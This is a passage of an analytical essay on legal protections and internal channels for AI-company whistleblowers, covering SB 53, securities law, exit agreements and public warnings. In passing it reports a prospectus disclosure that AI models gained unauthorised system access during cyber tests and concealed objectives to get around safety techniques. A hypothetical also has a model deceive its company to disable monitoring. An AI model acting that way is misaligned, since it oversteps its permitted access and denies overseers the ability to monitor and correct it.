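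Making sure someone can act on a report is harder than protecting the employee who made it. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if the company hasn't broken the law, and no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. Even if the law protects an employee's job, there might be nobody who can stop the release she warned about.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, instead relies on an existing state law that protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law sets no minimum number of casualties.

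### When a company misleads investors

Under securities law, insiders can also report that their company has deceived investors. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus contained very unusual warnings.

In its S-1, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that the concern existed even "within our organization", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Before the filing was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called extinction "a doozy of a risk factor", and State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted that the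 company would use less direct language, translating the danger into lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to more than 90 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If that is right, the incidents probably don't meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, although investors plainly had an interest in them.

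Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus still played down the danger. He objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. An insider might agree, but that alone wouldn't give her a securities violation to report.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion misleads investors. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, stated when it sold shares in 2005 that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued over payments it considered kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong. A company is liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states,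 or if the statement contains a false fact. It can also be liable for leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion, if they conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a reader of "We believe our conduct is lawful" would normally assume the company had asked a lawyer.

In another of the Court's examples, a junior lawyer doubts that a practice is legal but six senior colleagues approve it. The company can say it believes the practice is legal without mentioning the junior lawyer's doubts. By the same reasoning, an AI company that says it believes its safeguards are adequate doesn't deceive anyone by omitting one researcher's doubts. It might deceive people if nobody had tested the safeguards, or if testers had concluded that the safeguards failed.

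In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that saying nothing isn't fraud under Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC rule on misleading statements, even when another rule requires disclosure. A half-truth can be fraud, and the Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to cut demand for it sharply. Shareholders said the company should have discussed the rule in its reports.

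Companies have a stricter duty to disclose when they offer shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, leaves out a material fact that it was required to include. An insider who knew of a serious undisclosed incident when Anthropic listed might therefore have something to report even if the company had said nothing about the subject.

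A warning can be a half-truth if it describes as possible something that has already happened. Facebook told investors that other companies could misuse its users' data when, according to shareholders, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let the shareholders' lawsuit proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding it. An AI company takes a similar risk if it warns that a model "could" escape its controls when one already has. Anthropic reduced that risk by describing the four models' break-ins.

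Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% doesn't contradict the prospectus, because Anthropic warned of existential risk without giving a number. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. An insider would need a fact, such as a test result the company misdescribed, to show that investors were misled.

### Reporting to the SEC

Two federal laws protect people who report such deception. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other federal frauds or a breach of any SEC rule. They can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If the company punishes them for it, they normally have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and they can win reinstatement, lost pay and other damages. In *Murray v. UBS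 Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees don't have to prove their employer meant to retaliate, only that their report contributed to the decision to punish them.

Section 806 usually doesn't protect staff at a company that hasn't sold shares to the public. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. Google DeepMind's American staff already had it, because Google's parent company is listed.

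The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but it protects only people who report to the SEC. Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected violations to senior managers but before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him. An employee therefore qualifies for the law's protection, which includes double back pay, only if she writes to the SEC before the company retaliates. If her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC will pay her 10% to 30% of the money it collects.

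Neither law protects a leak to the press. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, auditors at Boeing, thought the company's computer controls were so weak that its financial reporting might break the law. They complained to managers and then spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Boeing fired them for it. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2011 because Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't list newspapers among the recipients it covers. The law could have protected their original complaints to managers.

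SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to any whistleblower award.

Under these rules, the SEC can act if a company has lied to investors about a dangerous model or broken a disclosure rule. It doesn't regulate AI safety itself, so a company that describes the danger accurately can usually carry on.

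### Speaking before a share listing

Coxon and Hubinger issued their warnings in September 2026, when Anthropic was under strict limits on what it could say. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It could not offer its shares to the general public until it filed publicly on 26 October. The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in a sale. After the public filing, Anthropic could promote the shares to investors within limits.

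The best-known slip was Google's. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with the company's founders days before its listing, as The Information recalled. Google had to add the interview's text to its prospectus. The SEC can also make a company postpone its share sale, and investors may be able to demand their money back.

Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, by a blogger and Anthropic investor who used to work on share listings, stresses that the restrictions bind only the company and its banks. Employees are in an awkward position because they can speak for themselves or for the company. A researcher who writes under her own name that AI may kill everyone isn't obviously trying to sell shares, but a senior employee who praises an unreleased model to reporters could look as if he is. Company lawyers can't easily enforce that distinction, so they tend to ask all staff not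 to discuss the subject.

Such an instruction can't lawfully stop anyone from going to the SEC, or a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. But an employee who posted publicly against a reasonable instruction about the listing could lose her job without protection from any of these whistleblower laws. Coxon faced less risk because he had already resigned. State of AI also called a publicity stunt unlikely given the timing, since banks preparing a huge share sale want such headlines kept out of the news.

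### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI tied departing employees' vested shares to non-disparagement agreements that had no end date. In September 2024, Saunders told a Senate committee that people who signed couldn't even reveal that the agreement existed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity, and reported that the company had given some departing employees only seven days to sign. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't cancel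 their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise had been mutual.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about other agreements at OpenAI. They said the company had required staff to give up any whistleblower award and to get its permission before giving information to federal authorities. If so, the terms very probably broke Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

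Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said that people who had signed them could disclose that they had, and that the company wouldn't enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. In its safety policy that October, Anthropic promised that future agreements wouldn't prevent people from raising such concerns publicly. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month.

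SB 53 has since made part of this compulsory. A frontier developer can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from making the reports described above. It must also tell covered staff about their rights, by posting a notice at work or writing to each of them every year. But the law doesn't forbid contracts that bar public criticism. For protection against those, staff depend mainly on promises that the companies made after bad publicity and could drop from future contracts. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, so a former employee who gives a journalist unpublished test results can be sued.

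### What Congress and Europe might add

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Current and former employees and independent contractors could report violations of federal law, weak security that might let somebody steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could remove these rights.

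The bill wouldn't protect disclosures to the press. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to protect them when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. They also worry that a company could defeat a claim by calling any response, however feeble, appropriate. And the bill leaves out employees of independent testing organisations that examine a company's models without being paid by it, although they may be the first to notice that the company has misreported the results. Gitau and colleagues campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, but these criticisms follow fairly directly from the bill's wording.

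Congress had apparently not passed the bill by early December 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it.

The Great American AI Act, a House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also has a section on whistleblowers. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, that could leave some insiders less protected. If Congress suspended SB 53's duty to report incidents, an engineer who revealed a hidden incident might no longer be reporting a violation of the law, and would then lose the protection that comes with it.

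The European Union protects more people. Its whistleblower directive covers contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who work for suppliers, as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Anyone protected can report within the company or go straight to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an online tool for anonymous reports about AI models.

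Europe also protects some disclosures to the press. An insider can go public if she has reported to an authority and it hasn't taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it. An uncontrolled AI could easily pose such a danger, but she would still have to report a breach of the rules. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents, so a dangerous practice is more likely to be a breach in Europe than in the United States.

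The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries. It should help a researcher in Dublin or Paris, but an engineer who works in San Francisco for an American employer probably couldn't use it to get her job back. A British law covers Google DeepMind's London staff. It protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety and, in limited circumstances, disclosures to the press.

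### Three speakers and three messages

Three hypothetical people work in California for a large AI developer that recently listed its shares. Two are employees: one tests models for dangerous behaviour, and the other trains models and has no safety duties. The third is a self-employed contractor who spends a few weeks trying to make models misbehave.

Each speaker has one of three things to say. The first is "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone". The second is that, during normal use, a model deceived the company in order to disable its monitoring, which greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, and that the company has missed the deadline for reporting it. The third is that the company told investors no such thing had ever happened. The table shows where American law, as of early December 2026, would protect each speaker against retaliation.

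| Speaker | Bare belief | Unreported incident | False statement to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Nowhere clearly | Attorney General, another government agency, a manager, the anonymous internal channel | SEC, Congress, a manager |
| Model-training engineer | Nowhere clearly | Attorney General, another government agency, a manager | SEC, Congress, a manager |
| Self-employed contractor | Nowhere clearly | Nowhere clearly | Possibly the SEC |

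The evaluator would be in a stronger position if she had evidence of a specific danger at her company as well as her belief. She could then take that evidence to the Attorney General or a manager. The engineer couldn't rely on doing the same unless a court counted him as a covered employee. LawAI thinks he can probably use the anonymous channel to report a violation, but the statute guarantees it only to covered employees.

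The contractor is in the weakest position. He can report the incident to the Attorney General or to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 requires to accept incident reports from the public, but neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law stops the company from ending his contract. He can also report the false statement to the SEC and may earn an award, but Dodd-Frank probably would not protect his contract because it forbids retaliation by an "employer". He would be better protected as an employee of a contracting firm. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley covers the employees of a listed company's contractors, although lower courts have disagreed about how broadly that ruling applies.

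The false statement might also breach SB 53, because it concerns catastrophic risk. If it does, either employee could report it to the state as well as to the SEC.

The table does not include the press. All three speakers may tell a journalist what they believe, at some risk to their jobs, but the incident is confidential, and telling a journalist about it could lead to both dismissal and a lawsuit. An insider whose fear rests on general reasoning can speak to almost anyone, though with little protection, while a colleague with hard evidence has much better protection but far fewer people she can safely tell.

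Anyone with such evidence should see a lawyer before giving it to anyone else, and federal law makes that fairly safe. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. It doesn't cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law, so the lawyer's first job may be to work out whether the company has broken one.

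## Does raising concerns inside the company work?

Internal reporting works fairly well for problems that a company wants to fix, such as theft or harassment. There is much less evidence that it works when the fix would be to delay or abandon a valuable product, which is often what a frightened AI researcher wants. The leading AI companies now have formal channels for both kinds of complaint, but they don't all handle these complaints the same way.

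### The channels

The most detailed comparison is *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The comparison sets out companies' own answers to the institute's survey. Anthropic and OpenAI issued new policies soon afterwards, and the table reflects them.

| Company | Who receives a safety concern | Anonymous reports | Public policy |
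|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, or a Compliance team that can take it to senior leaders or a board committee | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | The officer in charge of its safety policy, for breaches of that policy | Yes | In part |
| Google DeepMind | The board, an ethics officer, compliance staff, lawyers, HR or an outside party | Yes | A general code of conduct |
| xAI (late 2025) | Managers, lawyers or HR | Yes, with no stated technical protection | No |

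xAI's answers also indicated that its policy covered only violations of the law. An employee there who feared losing control of a perfectly legal model had no formal channel for saying so, at least until SB 53 required large developers to provide one for covered employees. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, declined to answer. Meta's written policy is reasonable on paper, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but the company has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

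In November 2025, the institute also scored the policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all averaged just under five out of ten, for different reasons. Anthropic scored ten for the range of people its policy protected and zero for how easy the policy was to find, because it was still private. OpenAI scored three on the first measure and ten on the second.

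OpenAI's current policy, dated 12 January 2026, treats reports of misconduct differently from reports of danger. If an employee reports fraud, OpenAI (2026) aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives her an update within 30 days. If she reports that a model is dangerous, the Compliance team consults experts and asks whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. It may then take the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline. An intentional breach of its safety policies counts as misconduct, so an employee who reports one gets the faster process.

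The difference makes sense because an investigator can establish whether somebody faked an invoice but can't settle a scientific dispute about alignment. But it means the safety channel mainly checks how the company made a decision. If leaders read the employee's evidence, understood it and chose to release the model anyway, the process has worked as designed. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

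Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. In December 2025 Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that the published policy covers only the third channel. Other misconduct falls under policies that were still private. OpenAI updated its own policy shortly afterwards, and in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew thought the two companies' policies could together push others to follow.

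Employees can use Anthropic's anonymous line to report breaches of the company's promises, but not of promises it has withdrawn. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated too.

Very little is known about how much staff use these channels. AIWI has campaigned for companies to publish figures on reports and outcomes, but none of the leading ones appears to have done so. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no publicly reported case of retaliation at OpenAI since its previous review that summer. That result would be expected whether the channel worked well or nobody dared to use it. Many concerns probably never reach a hotline. One Anthropic employee wrote that if he suspected a breach of the safety policy, he would just post in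 a suitable Slack channel, and OpenAI tells its staff that ordinary meetings are often the best place to raise safety concerns.

### Two million hotline reports

The evidence is much better outside the AI industry. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The records came from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems to over half of the Fortune 500 and runs Anthropic's anonymous line.

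According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the researchers rated a company as using its reporting system more actively if more employees made reports, they gave more detail and managers followed up more often. In the 2018 version of the study, an increase of one standard deviation in activity was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. A company one standard deviation above average is more active than roughly five-sixths of the others.

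Many internal complaints are therefore not necessarily a bad sign. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary for lawyers by Stubben and Welch (2018), compares a company whose employees report many problems internally to a family whose teenager brings up problems at the dinner table.

The study can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because managers who follow up on complaints are probably better at running a company in other ways, which might explain the difference. The researchers also found that fast-growing companies and those with weak governance were less likely to use their systems actively, according to a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. That is discouraging for AI companies. One OpenAI researcher wrote in 2025 that the company's workforce had roughly doubled every year he had been there.

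These benefits also may not fully extend to warnings about catastrophe. If an employee reports that her manager is faking expenses, an investigator can check the receipts, and the company saves money by stopping him. But if she reports that the next model may escape its developers' control, experts will disagree, the executives will have heard the argument before, and acting on it could cost billions. Lawsuits are also a worse measure of success for such warnings, because they reflect harm that comes back to the company. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders, and if it killed everyone, there would be no lawsuits to count.

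Who hears a concern seems to matter a great deal. James Detert and colleagues (2013) studied 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better when people took their ideas and concerns to the unit's leader, who could act on them, and worse when people spoke mainly to co-workers with little power to change anything. Staff in badly run units may have more to complain about, which could explain some of the second result. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that discussion among worried researchers does much good if no executive has to respond to it.

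Many employees say nothing. When Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 professionals and managers for a study published in 2003, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Fear of retaliation is one reason. AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

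The 90% figure doesn't establish that, because most people try internal channels first, as *Call on AI Companies* notes. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers reported internally, and both groups were equally likely to face retaliation, 95% of retaliation cases would involve internal reports. The figure does show that people who keep a complaint within the company can still face retaliation.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

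Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and technical secrets. He said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly found it helpful, and that he sent it to a couple of board members some weeks later, after a serious security incident. He said the company's leaders were very unhappy that he had shared it with the board members, and that HR gave him a formal warning.

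OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking. He had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI and asked for their comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared documents this way. According to him, the company objected to a reference to planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

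OpenAI disputes this. It told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". It also rejected his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined. But in his account the incident came after his memo, so the two sides may have been talking about different events.

Both accounts could be partly true. Sharing an internal document outside the company gave OpenAI a reason to act, and managers who were already angry about the memo may have been less forgiving than usual. Outsiders can't separate the two motives without knowing how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar documents. Unauthorised disclosure to third parties is still misconduct under OpenAI's 2026 policy, so anyone who warns the board today would be wise to follow every other rule carefully.

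The case is worrying because OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in protecting its secrets, so its leaders should have found the memo's concern easier to hear than a demand to stop training a model. But it is a single case, and apparently an unusual one. An OpenAI researcher wrote in 2025 that Aschenbrenner was the only person he knew of who had arguably lost his job there for acting on beliefs about existential risk. He said that people with such worries more often felt sidelined and chose to leave.

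### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

In February 2018 a Boeing employee asked a colleague in a message, "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft? I wouldn't." The colleague wouldn't either. The two were complaining about the flight simulators on which airlines would train their pilots, though people often quote the exchange as a verdict on the aircraft. Boeing gave the messages to investigators, and the public saw them in January 2020.

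Those two employees were talking to each other, but others raised their concerns with people who could have acted on them. In December 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design even though it had that vulnerability.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, emailed the head of the 737 programme about exhausted workers and rushed production. He recommended stopping the production line and said that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met the following month, Pierson said the military would halt operations over lesser safety problems. By his account, the programme head replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive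 and then, in February 2019, to the board. The production line was still running when the second crash happened less than three weeks later.

Investigators blamed the design of MCAS, among other things, and Boeing has said that Pierson's concerns about the factory had nothing to do with the crashes, so stopping the line might not have saved anyone. The engineer's question is the more painful example, because the engineer had identified the right fault three years early and the remedy, which Boeing later adopted, was well understood: have the system compare two sensors.

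Boeing had strong reasons not to look for problems with the 737 MAX. It was competing with a new Airbus model and was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. Some employees checked safety on behalf of the US regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

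### How worried people can build something reckless

Nobody at Boeing needed to want an unsafe aircraft, and an AI company can go wrong in the same way. One cause is that large organisations divide up responsibility. Suppose ten teams must each approve a new model, and each accepts a 1% chance that its own part will cause a disaster. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

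1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.096, or nearly 10%.

Each team may have made a defensible decision about its own part, but perhaps none would have approved the combined risk. A company can avoid this by making one person responsible for that combined risk, but only if that person can stop the release. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives.

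Competition can distort the decision even when somebody has all the relevant information. Financially, human extinction is no worse for a company's shareholders than bankruptcy, because they can't lose more than they invested. If slowing down carried a 20% chance that a rival would bankrupt the company, and racing ahead carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, a manager who cared only about the shareholders' money would race ahead.

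Few real managers are like that. But people who care a great deal about the rest of humanity can reach the same conclusion if they believe a more reckless company would take their company's place. Sometimes they may be right, but staff at several competing companies believe this about their own employer, and only one of those companies can be the most careful.

By mid-2026 the leaders of these companies publicly agreed with some of their worried staff. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. They all made this conditional on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone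 to slow the AI race* (2026) described an intense debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go, days after the company released GPT-6 Astra.

A researcher at an AI company can voice her fear, hear her chief executive agree with it and see no change in the training schedule, because no decision depends on her concern. For it to affect a release, the company would have to settle in advance which test result will stop the release, who must act on that result and by when. Safety frameworks are supposed to do this, but the Future of Life Institute found that those of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. An employee who wants her memo to matter could therefore ask for a specific written commitment, such as not releasing the model if it disables its own monitoring in more than a stated share of tests.

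She also has less leverage acting alone. If she refuses to work on a release, her manager can give the task to someone else. Fifty people who refused together would be much harder to replace, but each would need to know that the others were willing.

### The argument over speaking bluntly

In September 2025, Ishual and Bagiński argued on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, that people who had joined AI companies to make them safer but privately preferred a ban on AGI should say so openly. Their post, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, also called on them to press their employers to let colleagues do the same. Otherwise, it argued, governments would never learn how many experts would welcome an agreement to stop. Ishual, whose real name is Samuel Buteau, described friends at AI companies who feared losing face, or even their jobs, if they spoke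 openly.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He thought a ban was politically hopeless and didn't believe that alignment was so hard that only a ban could work. He thought a blunt public statement from someone like him would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce his influence. He didn't expect to be fired, but he worried that senior people would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening when it mattered.

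His main opponent in the comments was Nate Soares, whose book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out that same week. Soares said that policymakers were confused about whether the danger was real, partly because the people they looked to for a signal weren't giving one, and that elected officials had told him so. He saw a huge difference between a researcher who says AI is risky and one who says "please shut everyone down including me".

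Nanda and Soares agreed on more than their heated thread suggests. Nanda was sympathetic to changing opinion within the companies, for example by circulating a memo or posting frightening test results where everyone would see them. Soares accepted that a brave attempt of this kind was probably better than a public statement for a researcher without a public profile. He also thought governments would act somewhat more sensibly in all sorts of ways if they understood what the researchers believed, so his case did not depend on a ban being achievable.

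Nanda and Soares disagreed about how much difference it would make if a few more people spoke up. Nanda pointed out that Hinton was already warning of the danger, and that any new statements would join a "mess of disagreement". He said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, called for everything to be shut down. Soares thought that a dozen respected people inside one company could make it possible to discuss the view there, and that leaders might eventually follow.

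They also disagreed about what researchers who speak publicly owe their audience. Nanda explained that large companies let staff give interviews on the understanding that they will avoid inflammatory remarks, and withdraw permission from those who don't. He admitted that listeners might draw wrong conclusions from his own podcast appearances, which he considered a real drawback, but he thought the appearances were still worthwhile. Soares argued that a company that let researchers discuss their hopes for alignment but not their horror at the race was using them to reassure the public. He called this "alignmentwashing" and thought researchers in that position should push back or leave and explain why. Nanda replied that people can infer little from a company's cautious press office about how its engineers or executives will behave in a crisis.

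I find Soares more persuasive on the interviews. A researcher who discusses the dangers of AI on a podcast but leaves out his belief that the whole industry should stop gives listeners a false idea of expert opinion, whereas staying out of public debate misleads hardly anyone. Nanda does not hold that belief, so this doesn't apply to him. He also has direct experience of influence inside the company, which Soares lacks, although another commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind had come to agree with Soares. That commenter recalled being afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI even when he hardly cared about keeping the job, and thought that quiet influence could reinforce the taboo it was meant to get around.

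Events in 2026 tested some of these claims. Far more than 50 employees signed the July letter on slowing AI development, but it didn't call for a shutdown, so it doesn't disprove Nanda's prediction about the stronger statement. Company leaders began to endorse a pause, as Soares had hoped. It is hard to say whether outspoken staff brought this about, because the models were also becoming visibly more dangerous. A participant in the 2025 debate had argued that policymakers in Washington changed their minds about AI after seeing ChatGPT, and that a few brave people had little to do with it.

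Hubinger's and Marks's statements in September are a closer test. Both men were blunt about extinction and kept their jobs. Soares had already cited Hubinger in 2025 as proof that Anthropic tolerated such candour. But Nanda worried about a less visible consequence, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its executives now take the two men less seriously. Google might also be less tolerant than Anthropic, whose founders share the fear.

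Nanda had expected further warnings to be lost in the existing noise, but Coxon's drew attention that same month. Mowshowitz's *AI #185* described a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept a view to themselves admit to it once they see others doing so. He wrote that it had begun before Coxon resigned and that the resignation greatly accelerated it. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Nanda could still be right that a ban will never pass, since introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

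## What happens when insiders go public?

Public warnings from AI company staff have helped to change employment contracts, and in September 2026 one drew the attention of senators from both parties. There is much weaker evidence that any warning has changed how a company trains or releases a model. Most of these warnings have contained very few new facts, so outsiders have had to decide how far to trust the speaker.

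### Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 and wrote online that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it built AGI. TIME reported that he also refused to sign the company's exit agreement, although he believed this would cost him millions of dollars in shares. He has said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later reversed its policy, so he seems to have lost nothing, though he couldn't have known that when he refused.

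On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

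1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
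4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for the companies. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go to the public. Saunders gave the example of an employee whose company allows itself 30 days to respond to a concern. If she hears nothing in that time, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can.

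Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work there depended on people trusting one another to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation." His objection has some merit as a criticism of the fourth principle, because researchers who fear that a colleague may publish an internal discussion will write less down. It has very little as a criticism of the first, which covers only opinions and public facts.

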